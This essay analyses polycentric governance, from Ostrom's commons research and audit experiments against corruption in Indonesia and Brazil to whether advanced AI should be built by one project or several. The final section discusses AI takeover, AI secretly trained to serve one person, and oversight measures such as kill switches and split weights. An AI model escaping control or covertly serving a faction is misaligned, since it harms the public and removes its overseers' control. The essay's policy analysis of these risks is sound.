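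The last row of the table covers only the four groups, out of six, that chose to write their own rules when given the chance. The two that declined earned 56% of the maximum and broke their informal agreements 42% of the time. The results in the last row are less impressive than they look, because the four groups that chose to write rules may simply have contained more cooperative people. All the players in this part of the research had also played in earlier rounds.

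Later experiments mostly confirm the value of talking and cast more doubt on punishment. In an experiment published in 2016 that used a different kind of shared project, fines didn't increase cooperation, whether or not players could talk. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2021), in *Covenants before the swords*, studied groups whose members differed. Most agreements in these groups aimed at equality, which kept total earnings well below the maximum. Groups that talked first rarely needed to punish, but groups that began by punishing were less likely to reach an agreement afterwards.

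The economist Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar game in Colombian villages whose residents depend on natural resources. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while in five others the researchers announced the harvest limit that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. Players under the imposed rule took more from the forest than players who could talk. This supports letting users make their own rules, at least when the alternative is an outside rule that is so weakly enforced.

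### Climate policy

The atmosphere is one of the hardest shared resources for this theory. Nobody can keep polluters out of it, and there are billions of them, too many to meet in one place. Elinor Ostrom herself wrote in 1998 that local users have no incentive to limit their use if outsiders will take whatever they leave.

In her last writings she nevertheless argued for a polycentric approach to climate change. *Polycentricity in Global Governance* (McGinnis 2016) summarizes her view that changes in policy and behavior at every level could make the response more effective. Cities, companies and households could begin without waiting for a global treaty, and others could copy what worked.

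Ostrom's argument is convincing for measures that also bring enough local benefits. Suppose a city can cut a ton of emissions for $30 by replacing coal heating, and the cleaner air saves its residents $40 in medical costs. The city has a reason to act whatever other cities do. Now suppose the next ton costs $80 to cut and brings $40 in local benefits and $100 in benefits elsewhere. The world would gain, but the city would lose $40, so it will probably wait for others. The argument therefore supports starting early more than it supports expecting local action to be enough.

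### Whether many centers also limit abuse

Almost all of this evidence is about performance: service in the police studies, catches in the lobster figures, and money in the experiments. Good performance doesn't rule out abuse of power, since a police force can answer calls promptly and still mistreat the people it arrests.

Ferguson is a small suburb of St. Louis, one of the areas where Elinor Ostrom's team had found small police departments doing well. But in 2015 the US Justice Department reported that Ferguson had pushed its police to raise revenue through fines and that officers routinely violated the rights of Black residents. The case shows why good average ratings can't establish whether small forces abuse their power less than large ones. It doesn't refute the earlier studies, which examined other questions and took place forty years before.

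The Ostroms thought that having many centers of decision-making limits abuse through redundancy, appeals to other authorities, and rule-making by the people affected.

Elinor Ostrom illustrated redundancy with a coast that contains three fisheries. If one agency makes the rules for all of them and has a one-in-ten chance of getting them badly wrong, the whole coast fails 10% of the time. If three independent authorities each have the same chance of error, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. The same arithmetic applies if the danger is a corrupt or tyrannical authority instead of a mistaken one.

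Dividing the coast does not make any particular harbor safer, though, since each still faces a 10% risk. The chance that at least one of the three fails rises from 10% to 27%, but the chance that all three fail together becomes much smaller. Redundancy is therefore a good tradeoff if the surviving harbors can help the one that failed.

It also depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose each authority still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures have a shared cause, such as a fishing company that bribes all three. The chance that all three fail is then about 5%, or fifty times higher than in Ostrom's example. Harbors that copy their rules from the same adviser have a milder version of this problem. Polycentric systems encourage such copying because it spreads good ideas, but it also makes their failures less independent.

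In a polycentric system, people whom one authority mistreats can appeal to another. Elinor Ostrom expected local tyrannies to occur, and she wanted larger general-purpose governments, with courts, to protect everyone's rights. Her best example is salmon fishing in Washington State. State and federal agencies dominated the fishery until the mid-1970s, when a court upheld Indian tribes' right, under treaties more than a century old, to half the fish passing through their usual fishing areas. The state then had to manage the salmon together with 21 tribes. According to Ostrom, the new arrangement also appeared to work much better, because the tribes paid attention to particular stocks and the state could assure each group that the others were conserving fish too.

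Ferguson's residents also benefited from another authority, because the Justice Department could investigate the city and a federal court could supervise reforms. But in both cases, the appeal worked because a higher government could overrule a lower one on a question of rights. A polycentric system that relies on such appeals needs a fairly strong center, which brings its own dangers. Argentina's presidents, for example, could remove a provincial despot, but they could also leave one in place if he was an ally.

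Finally, people who live under a rule have reason to notice when it harms them and to change it. Aligica and Tarko regard this self-correction as the crucial feature of polycentric systems. They quote Elinor Ostrom, who admits that opportunists can take over any institution but argues that several centers of power at different scales give citizens more chances to intervene. This is plausible if the people affected can really take part. A renter in Ferguson who lost a day's pay to attend court over a traffic ticket had little influence on the rules for traffic fines.

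### Domination, blame and selected successes

Critics reply that formal independence among centers doesn't give people equal influence over them, and that more centers give a large company more places to win. The company can lobby the town council, the water district and the state legislature in the same month, and sue if it loses, while a tenant may struggle to attend one meeting.

Rules that work well can also favor the strong. On the Nepalese canal, votes are proportional to water shares, so branches with 89 of the 177 shares could outvote the rest. That is reasonable for deciding when to repair the main channel but riskier if the majority wants to change how the shares are divided. Maine's harbor gangs protect the lobsters partly by keeping people out, and a newcomer the gang dislikes has few ways to object.

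Elinor Ostrom acknowledged much of this. Her list of the limits of local control includes domination by elites who change only the rules they expect to profit from, and unfair exclusion of people for reasons unrelated to whether they can be trusted. She thought such domination was worst in places that are hard to leave. Her remedy was again a larger government, so the criticism still fully applies wherever the same elite controls that government too.

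It can also be hard to tell who is responsible when many bodies share a task. If a suburb's officer makes an arrest, the county's laboratory mishandles the evidence and the state's prosecutor drops the case, each can blame the others. The police studies partly answer this concern, because residents rarely had two departments doing the same job. Citizens can probably follow who does what when each body has a distinct task, but shared decisions are harder to trace, and a well-informed company has an advantage in tracing them too.

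A more technical criticism is that researchers studied too many successes. Scholars are more likely to study a village with a well-designed canal than one where the farmers gave up. Elinor Ostrom's team screened over 500 published case studies and found enough detail on 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the 25 irrigation systems in the sample that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a higher share than among the government-run ones, but that share doesn't measure how often farmers who try to organize succeed.

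The criticism is fair but easy to overstate, since the sample included failures, and 11 of the 44 fishing groups had no organization at all. Michael Cox and colleagues later reviewed about a hundred other studies and found that two-thirds supported the design principles. In Nepal, a larger comparison that eventually covered 229 irrigation systems showed that farmers' own systems produced more and distributed water more fairly than government systems, after adjusting for differences in their surroundings. The results for forests were less favorable. Among 163 forests, those in official protected areas were no denser than those under other kinds of ownership and use. Elinor Ostrom concluded that the type of governance mattered less than whether the rules fit the place and whether users thought them legitimate.

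Definitions of polycentricity can also hide failures. *Polycentric Governance* (Tarko 2015) uses "polycentric" only for productive social orders that nobody designed, and Aligica and Tarko similarly require that members find the rules useful. Whenever a fragmented system serves people badly, a defender can say that it wasn't truly polycentric, which makes the theory impossible to refute.

Aligica and Tarko also help solve this problem by listing ten ways a polycentric order can break down, including a monopoly that keeps new bodies out, a hierarchy that takes over everyday decisions, and decisions based on power instead of law. Researchers could check a large set of local governments for these warning signs, wait ten years, and compare how many residents had complained of extortion, unlawful arrests or rigged votes. Such a test would bear directly on abuse and include the places where people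 tried to govern themselves and failed.

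## Whether decentralized countries are less corrupt

After decades of research, economists still disagree about whether decentralized countries are less corrupt. Theory doesn't settle the question, because decentralization makes officials easier to watch in some ways and easier to corrupt in others.

Shah's *Corruption and Decentralized Public Governance* argues that stronger local government reduces corruption in the long run, because it breaks the national government's monopoly on power and lets citizens monitor officials and demand corrections. Villagers, for example, can see whether their new school has a roof, and they can vote out a corrupt mayor without voting against a national government they like.

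*Political decentralization and corruption* (Fan, Lin and Treisman, 2008) lists reasons to doubt that decentralized countries are less corrupt. Local officials can hide theft at least as well as national ones, and journalists and watchdog groups tend to concentrate on the national government, where the stakes are higher. Voters also judge a mayor on many things besides honesty.

The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee added the danger of local capture, in which a wealthy local group controls the government. Fisman and Gatti's *Decentralization and Corruption* summarizes their argument as a tradeoff. Suppose a program is meant to supply poor farmers with irrigation water. Officials in a ministry may sell the water to richer farmers, who can afford bribes, but if the village council runs the program, the largest landowner may control the council and take the water. Which is worse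 depends on the place, so Bardhan and Mookherjee make no general prediction.

### How more permits can mean more bribes

In *Corruption*, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argued that corruption is very high under weak governments that do not control their own agencies. To see why, suppose builders need official approval, and 12 − *P* projects go ahead when the bribes for each project total *P* thousand dollars.

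A single corrupt official who charges a bribe of *P* collects *P*(12 − *P*), which is highest when *P* is 6. Six projects go ahead and the official makes 36.

Now suppose every project needs permits from two officials. Together they would do best by charging 3 each and making 18 each. But if one raises the bribe to 4, only one project drops out, so that official makes 20 and the other makes 15. Both have this incentive, and 4 each is the only outcome where neither would gain by changing their own bribe. With *n* officials, each charges 12/(*n* + 1).

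| Officials who must all approve | Bribe to each | Total per project | Projects that go ahead | All bribes collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

Builders pay more as the number of officials grows, and the officials collect less. Fan and colleagues compare this to overgrazing, another common-pool problem.

The result reverses if any one of several offices can issue the same permit. Builders then go to the cheapest office, and unless the officials collude, they undercut one another until bribes are close to zero and nearly all 12 projects go ahead. So it matters a great deal whether more centers of authority give people more offices to choose from or more approvals to obtain. A factory owner has a choice when provinces compete for the factory, but faces three possible vetoes when a town, a province and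 a ministry must all approve it.

Competition between offices helps only if the applicant qualifies for the permit. If a builder wants approval for an unsafe building, rival inspectors will accept a smaller bribe to approve it.

Truck drivers in the Indonesian province of Aceh had to pay bribes at one checkpoint after another, which resembles the case with many vetoes. Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron found that when soldiers and police withdrew and the number of checkpoints fell, officers at the remaining checkpoints charged more, as the model predicts.

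It is less certain that the model describes levels of government. A country that abolishes its provinces may need more agencies in the capital to do their work, so a builder may need just as many approvals. Local officials who hope for higher office may also stay honest to protect their reputations.

### Comparisons between countries

Fisman and Gatti compared 57 countries, using averages for 1980 to 1995. They measured decentralization by the regional and local share of public spending, and corruption by a business consultancy's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 (least corrupt) to 1. They adjusted for income, civil liberties and population. Countries whose regional and local share was 14 percentage points higher scored about 0.09 lower on corruption, or 40% of a standard deviation. Adding other controls, such as ethnic divisions or colonial history, reduced the estimate by at most about 30%.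 But when they measured corruption by German exporters' reports of kickbacks in 43 countries, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman found in 2000 that federations had a reputation for more corruption than unitary states. Fan and colleagues report that when he reviewed the evidence in 2007, this difference disappeared as he added countries, and the link between decentralized spending and lower corruption weakened once he took religious traditions into account. Religion matters because several historically Protestant countries, including Denmark, have both little corruption and a lot of local spending, and the spending may not be what keeps corruption low.

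Fan, Lin and Treisman used a survey from 1999 and 2000 in which the World Bank asked managers of more than 9,000 firms in 80 countries how often firms like theirs had to make irregular payments to get things done. Their main analysis covered about 6,700 firms in 67 countries.

Bribery was more common in countries with more tiers of government. With each additional tier, managers were 6.7 percentage points less likely to say that bribery "never" happened and 2.6 points more likely to say that it "always" did. These differences are large, since only about a third of managers answered "never" and 9% "always". The pattern was especially strong for business licenses and tax collection, but it was absent among the richer half of the countries.

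Bribery was also more common where local governments employed more people relative to their revenue, and less common where they collected more revenue. The chance of a "never" answer was 14 percentage points higher where regional and local revenue came to 15% of the economy than where it came to 5%. This fits the argument that officials who share in local growth have less reason to press businesses for money. But higher local revenue was not associated with a smaller total cost of bribes. Whether a country was a federation or elected its local leaders made no clear difference.

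Ivanyna and Shah (2010), in *Decentralization (Localization) & Corruption*, were more optimistic. They studied governments below the state and provincial level in 182 countries because, they argued, earlier comparisons had lumped very different units together. The Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, for example, has more than 200 million people, so giving it more power does little to bring government closer to its residents. Countries with more powerful local governments had less corruption under every corruption measure and statistical method in the study. Political decentralization mattered even after controlling for fiscal decentralization, and voters' ability to hold officials to account mattered more than competition between jurisdictions.

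The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a country can have strong local governments without many tiers. In Fan and colleagues' data, Sweden has three tiers, including the national government, and Uganda has six. Their measure of local elections also records only whether elected leaders run the local governments, not how much those leaders control, and voters have little basis for judging an elected mayor who has no budget.

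### Why the results conflict

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Freille, Haque and Kneller (2007), in *Federalism, decentralisation and corruption*, used data on up to 174 countries and found that decentralized budgets were associated with less corruption and federal constitutions with more, even when they considered both together. Unitary countries with high local spending and little corruption, such as Denmark, count in favor of decentralization in a study of budgets but against it in a study of constitutions. *The Causes of Corruption* (2010) compared Chinese provinces and cities and similarly found that fiscal decentralization reduced corruption while administrative decentralization increased it.

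Corruption is even harder to measure. Most studies use ratings based on the impressions of experts and businesspeople. In 2000 the World Bank's index ranked Argentina 103rd and Macedonia 114th of 185 countries. Yet in a survey from the late 1990s, Argentines were three and a half times as likely as Macedonians to say that an official had asked them for a bribe or expected one. Fan and colleagues suspect that experts partly infer how corrupt a country is from things they believe cause corruption, such as a lack of press freedom. If some experts also believe that federalism breeds corruption, a study based on their ratings will seem to confirm that belief.

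Surveys of firms avoid that problem, but managers may be afraid to answer honestly. The surveys also miss businesses that never opened because the bribes were too high, and in the permit example that is most businesses. Neither kind of data is good at detecting local capture, because a landowner who controls the council doesn't need to bribe it. Decentralization could therefore replace bribery with capture and appear in the data to have reduced corruption.

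Other differences between countries can also make the comparison misleading. In Fan and colleagues' survey, all six countries with six tiers of government are in Africa: Cameroon, Ghana, Kenya, Senegal, Tanzania and Uganda. They adjusted for income, among other factors, but these countries probably have more in common that affects bribery. In one of their checks, the number of tiers had no relationship with bribery in the courts. This is mildly reassuring, because a generally corrupt country should have had more bribery there too.

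Finally, corruption may affect how decentralized a country is. A corrupt national government may keep control of the budgets that are easiest to steal from. Predatory rulers may add tiers of government to create jobs for their allies. Honest local officials probably collect more tax, so high local revenue could be a result of low corruption. *Localizing Development*, a World Bank book, raises reverse causation as a problem for Fisman and Gatti's work.

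Fisman and Gatti used legal history to try to rule out the possibility that corruption affects decentralization. Countries whose law descends from the French system tend to be more centralized than those with English common law, and today's corruption cannot have changed which system a country inherited. When they used only the differences in decentralization that legal origin predicts, the estimated benefit of moving from fully central to fully local spending grew from 0.67 to 1.12 points on the corruption scale. This method assumes that legal origin affects corruption only through decentralization, which is doubtful because legal origin may also affect how well courts protect property. Their statistical test found no such problem, but it compares the legal traditions with one another and would miss a flaw they all share.

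Newer studies have looked at when decentralization reduces corruption. According to Fan and colleagues, a 2007 study by Ruben Enikolopov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that, among developing countries with older political parties, those with a larger local share of revenue had less corruption on one of two measures. This lends some support to William Riker's view that parties determine how well a federation works.

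*Tying decentralization and income redistribution to fight corruption* (2023) used data on rich and developing countries from 1980 to 2016. Fiscal and administrative decentralization reduced corruption only in combination with lower income inequality, and the benefit grew as inequality fell. This fits Bardhan and Mookherjee's theory, since a village without a dominant landowner is harder to capture. However, the study mostly relies on perceptions of corruption, and its budget figures do not show how freely local governments could decide what to tax or buy.

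Comparing countries probably cannot settle the question. There are fewer than 200 of them, they differ in too many ways, and nobody can assign their constitutions at random.

### Watching village roads in Indonesia

Researchers can, however, randomly vary how much oversight local officials get. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) did this in 608 villages on Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a national grant. The grant was typically about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers.

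Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them, before construction began, that an audit was certain. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much material the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid its workers. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. He also had several test roads built to see how much sand and gravel is normally lost during honest construction.

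| Share of reported spending that was missing | Usual audit risk | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main items in the road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Road and related projects | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Materials only | 24.0% | 16.2% |
| Unskilled labor only | 31.2% | 23.1% |

Olken concluded that audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third. The estimates ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 points depending on the statistical method, and the separate results for materials and labor were not statistically significant.

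Olken also tested local monitoring. The village teams had to account for their spending at public meetings, but usually only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults came, most of them from the village elite. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations. In others, the invitations came with anonymous comment forms, and the responses were summarized at the meeting. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but on average neither measure clearly reduced missing spending.

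Invitations substantially reduced missing wages but did not reduce missing materials, which were about three-quarters of the cost. Workers know whether they were paid and have a strong reason to complain if they weren't. A thin layer of gravel harms everyone a little, so each villager can leave the complaining to someone else. Comment forms helped only when schools distributed them. Village officials favored their supporters when handing out the forms, a small-scale example of local capture.

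Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were matters such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. Auditors did not check hiring, and officials facing an audit gave more project jobs to their relatives.

Audits worked best where the village head faced reelection within two years. Missing spending there fell to about 6%. Outside auditors could find missing money that villagers could not easily detect, and villagers could then vote out a head whom the courts would seldom punish.

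Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found more benefit from local monitoring. The invitations and comment forms considerably reduced missing spending in villages that weren't guaranteed an audit, but had no effect in villages that were. The researchers argue that people take less part in monitoring when they trust someone else to do it. If so, Olken's average hid the benefit by combining the two groups, and the effects of separate safeguards can't simply be added together. Jenna Bednar's case for having several safeguards assumes that each still works when another is present, but here the auditors seem to have partly replaced the villagers.

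### Brazil's audit lottery

The Indonesian experiment covered one small project in each village. Brazil's national government ran a similar program for twelve years, auditing towns' use of federal money. From 2003 it chose towns of up to 500,000 people in a public lottery held alongside the national lottery. By February 2015 auditors had visited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each town, examining its accounts and checking whether the clinic or school it had paid for existed. The auditors were well paid and were hired through competitive exams. The agency published their reports online and sent them to prosecutors and others.

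Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to measure the lasting effect of an audit. Among towns drawn in the same lottery, those that had been audited before had 7.9% fewer cases of corruption than those audited for the first time. Cases of mismanagement did not clearly fall, which suggests that mayors had become more careful about stealing rather than better at running a town.

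That is a much smaller effect than in Indonesia, but the two figures measure different things. Olken measured how officials behaved when they knew an audit was coming, while Avis and colleagues measured the effect that remained years after an audit, compared with towns that also knew they might be chosen for one. That possibility probably improved those towns too, which would make the program's full effect larger than 8%.

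News of the audits reached other towns. In towns with an AM radio station, corruption fell by 7.5% for each neighboring town that auditors had visited, and in towns with local television it fell by 10.4%. Towns without local media showed no such effect.

An audit also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by 20%. Avis and colleagues built a model of mayors' decisions and estimated that fear of legal consequences explained 72% of the fall in corruption, with voters playing a smaller part. This split depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the 8% fall itself. If legal consequences do matter most, that would help explain why so much money still went missing in Indonesia, where prosecutions were rare.

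The savings were useful but modest. A typical town received 15 million reais a year in federal money, and auditors found that about 30% of the funds they examined had been diverted. An 8% reduction would save about 355,000 reais a year and leave more than four million missing. The study counted cases rather than the amount stolen, so this estimate assumes that the two fall in proportion.

In a separate experiment, the audit agency told 120 Brazilian towns in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. According to Avis and colleagues, this temporary rise in the risk of an audit reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Puerto Rico's audit program, reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect faded in later rounds.

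### Local money and outside auditors

Neither experiment compared local government with central government, because the villages in Java and the towns in Brazil all spent the money themselves. The results show that outside audits make local spending less corrupt, but not whether a ministry building the same roads would have lost more or less than 28% of the money.

With that limit, the evidence favors giving elected local governments real responsibility and a substantial income of their own, while limiting the number of offices that can each block a citizen or a business. Support for local income comes from more than the survey of firms. According to *Localizing Development*, Fisman and Gatti also found a link between American states' dependence on federal transfers and convictions of state officials for abusing their office. In Brazil, too, corruption tends to be worse in towns that receive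 more federal money. But poor towns will always need transfers, and outside audits are most useful there.

The case for fewer vetoes rests more on theory, but it is easy to act on. A country can keep all its tiers of government and still let a shopkeeper get a license from one office. Local elections are valuable for other reasons, but the evidence that they reduce corruption without outside help is weak.

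The best-supported form of supervision is a national audit agency that publicizes its findings to local voters, ideally before an election, and can refer cases to prosecutors who will act on them. Auditing towns chosen by lottery also makes it harder for a president to punish opponents by choosing which mayors to investigate, a power much like the Indian national government's power to suspend state governments. The president may still influence which of the resulting cases go to court.

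These audits also cover only what towns do with federal money, so a country that relies on national auditors to control its mayors still needs courts, a legislature or an independent press that can investigate theft in the national ministries.

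## One advanced AI project or several

A national audit agency can check a mayor's accounts because it employs better accountants than the town does. Governments that want to supervise advanced AI are often in a weaker position, because private companies build and run the strongest systems. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing power grew rapidly while the share held by governments and universities shrank.

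AI capability is the power to build and run the strongest AI systems, while authority over AI is the power to make binding rules about them. A country can concentrate one and disperse the other. For example, authority is concentrated and capability is dispersed when one national regulator supervises five competing companies. The reverse is true when nine governments jointly own the only advanced laboratory.

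Capability is centralized when one project is far ahead of all others, and multipolar when several developers or states have comparable capability. Access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, affects how widely capability spreads because anyone who has the weights can run a copy. Developers of open-weight models publish them.

| Arrangement | Who can build the strongest systems | Who can stop them |
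|---|---|---|
| One national project | One government or its contractor | That government |
| One international project | One organization | The member governments, jointly or by veto |
| A few firms | A handful of companies | Each company and its government |
| Many firms | Dozens of companies in many countries | Many governments, each for its own firms |
| Open weights | Still only a few, but anyone with enough chips can run and modify the results | Nobody, once the weights are public |

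### Who has the strongest systems in late 2026

Advanced AI capability is currently spread across several companies, though a few American ones hold most of it. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, compared models on nine tests in late October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Five companies, one of them Chinese, each had the best model on at least one test.

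*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the proprietary models, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures show a larger gap. *Open-weight models*, from the research organization Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber skills such as exploiting security flaws. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private figures are probably more accurate, because developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt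 its index in October to rely mostly on private material, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, though several tests changed at the same time.

All these figures cover models that outsiders can test. The leading labs have stronger, unreleased models, and Raschka notes that these labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab uses a model internally for two months before selling it, a measured gap of three months is actually five months.

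The hardware is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers used, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Chips in use, December 2025 | Likely range |
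|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest. Anthropic rents from SpaceX, which has a competing lab, so Anthropic is less independent than its ranking suggests.

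### Hadshar and Davidson's comparison

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do essentially any economically useful task as well as people can. The strongest argument for a single national project is that it could pool the country's chips, guard one set of secrets, and slow down at a dangerous moment without losing customers to a domestic rival.

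Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They mostly use "Western" to mean American, and they use "centralizing" to mean merging all the projects or closing all but the leading one.

Competing companies have a reason to rush, because one that spends two extra months on safety testing may lose customers to its rivals. They are spending as if speed matters. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

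A single project would end the race between American companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit might be modest because regulation could also slow the race and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry also has benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and some publish safety research to appear more responsible than the rest.

The effect of a single project on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can pause with less risk of being overtaken. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or blockading Taiwan, whose factories American developers depend on. A government that had justified the project as a race against China might also find it politically difficult to stop.

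*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, describes how China could catch up by pooling its computing power. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world's advanced computing power and puts two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, into one national effort, while OpenAI has only 5% to 10%. Newer figures make this less likely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That puts the total at about two million, so China would have needed almost nine-tenths of its AI chips to match OpenAI alone.

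Anthropic also wants democracies to have a large lead over China, but through measures that don't require a merger. It has called for tighter controls on Chinese labs' access to advanced chips, action against their copying of American models, and faster adoption of AI in democracies.

A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, though if it grew large enough, it might have as many employees and buildings to protect as the separate projects combined. It would also be a more valuable target, which could attract heavier attacks before its defenses were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think model weights would be harder to steal from one project but that China would try harder to steal them. So merging would probably do more to protect the weights from less capable thieves than from China. They add that the government could provide or require strong security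 for several projects.

Their main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. A lab with no rival has less reason to sell its best system, so its leaders could keep it for themselves. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover a secret loyalty, where someone has trained the AI to covertly serve a particular person. The project would also probably work more closely with the government, because the president can pay much closer attention to one project than to five.

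A single project would also reduce public access to advanced AI. Competition pushes companies to sell better AI sooner and at lower prices, which gives everyone else more power. A single project could let many firms adapt and sell its models, but its leaders or the government could cancel that policy later. With several competing companies, access depends less on such a policy, because a company that stops selling good products to keep them for itself loses money to its competitors.

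Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralizing advanced AI development in one project would be good or bad, but they think it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. For example, a single project could be limited to basic training and safety testing, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies.

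### If AI takeover is the larger danger

Some critics think AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power themselves, is more likely. They point out that each additional project is another chance to build such a system. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 23%. They also note that a project's leaders could establish a dictatorship only if they could control their AI.

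Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and they acknowledge that they have not modeled the tradeoff. Whether a single project is safer can depend on that estimate. Suppose merging projects into one would cut the risk of AI takeover by a quarter but add four percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 8% should then oppose merging, because it would lower that risk by only two points, while someone who puts it at 40% should support merging, because it would lower the risk by ten.

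The critics' argument still depends on the single project being careful. If merging made the race with China worse, or the government appointed someone reckless to run the project, the risk of takeover could rise instead of falling. The argument also assumes that the project would use its freedom from domestic competition to slow down, which its founders may not have intended.

### How several projects could become one

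The number of advanced AI developers could also shrink without a decision to merge projects. Training may become so expensive that the market supports fewer companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this alone would leave only one, since the market can support a second developer if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a financial crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

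A faster route is AI that does AI research. Each better AI speeds up the research that produces the next, a process called an intelligence explosion. Suppose two labs are three months apart, and each lab's research becomes ten times faster once its AI can do the work of its scientists. When the second lab reaches that point, the first has already worked at the higher speed for three months. It is now 30 months of ordinary progress ahead, ten times its original lead, although the second lab is still only three months behind on the calendar.

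Such a gap could give the first lab a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a project in that position might, for example, automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly or sabotage competing projects. The project could become a world government in practice even if nobody had planned one, and it alone would decide whether to give power back.

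How likely this is depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts and how much the leader still needs from others. Suppliers can slow down a lab that must buy new chips from Taiwan, but a lab that improves mainly through better software may not need them. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to gain world power, because its government can watch it and take it over. A government project has no higher authority that can do this. Outsiders would find it even harder to restrain a coalition that includes the main chip-making countries, so the checks inside the coalition would matter more.

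Hadshar and Davidson think several measures together could make a decisive advantage very unlikely. Outside inspectors could watch how the leading developer trains and uses its AI. Governments could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell competing developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. These measures are sensible, but governments would need to have them in force before the leader pulled far ahead, while they could still make it comply.

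### Sharing control of an international project

If one project might end up with that much power, there is a good case for putting several governments in charge of it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organization that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to chip production. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

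| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies, by purchase | 23% |

Voting power would depend on ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

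The second condition matters because the United States might otherwise be able to outvote all the other members. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves out the founders' condition, and without it the other members might have no veto.

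The other founders would also have some physical control. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights. Engineers can split a secret so that, for example, any six of nine holders can recover it but five learn nothing. These safeguards are attractive because they do not depend on a court. However, a switch that any founder can use also lets one hostile or badly advised government stop everything.

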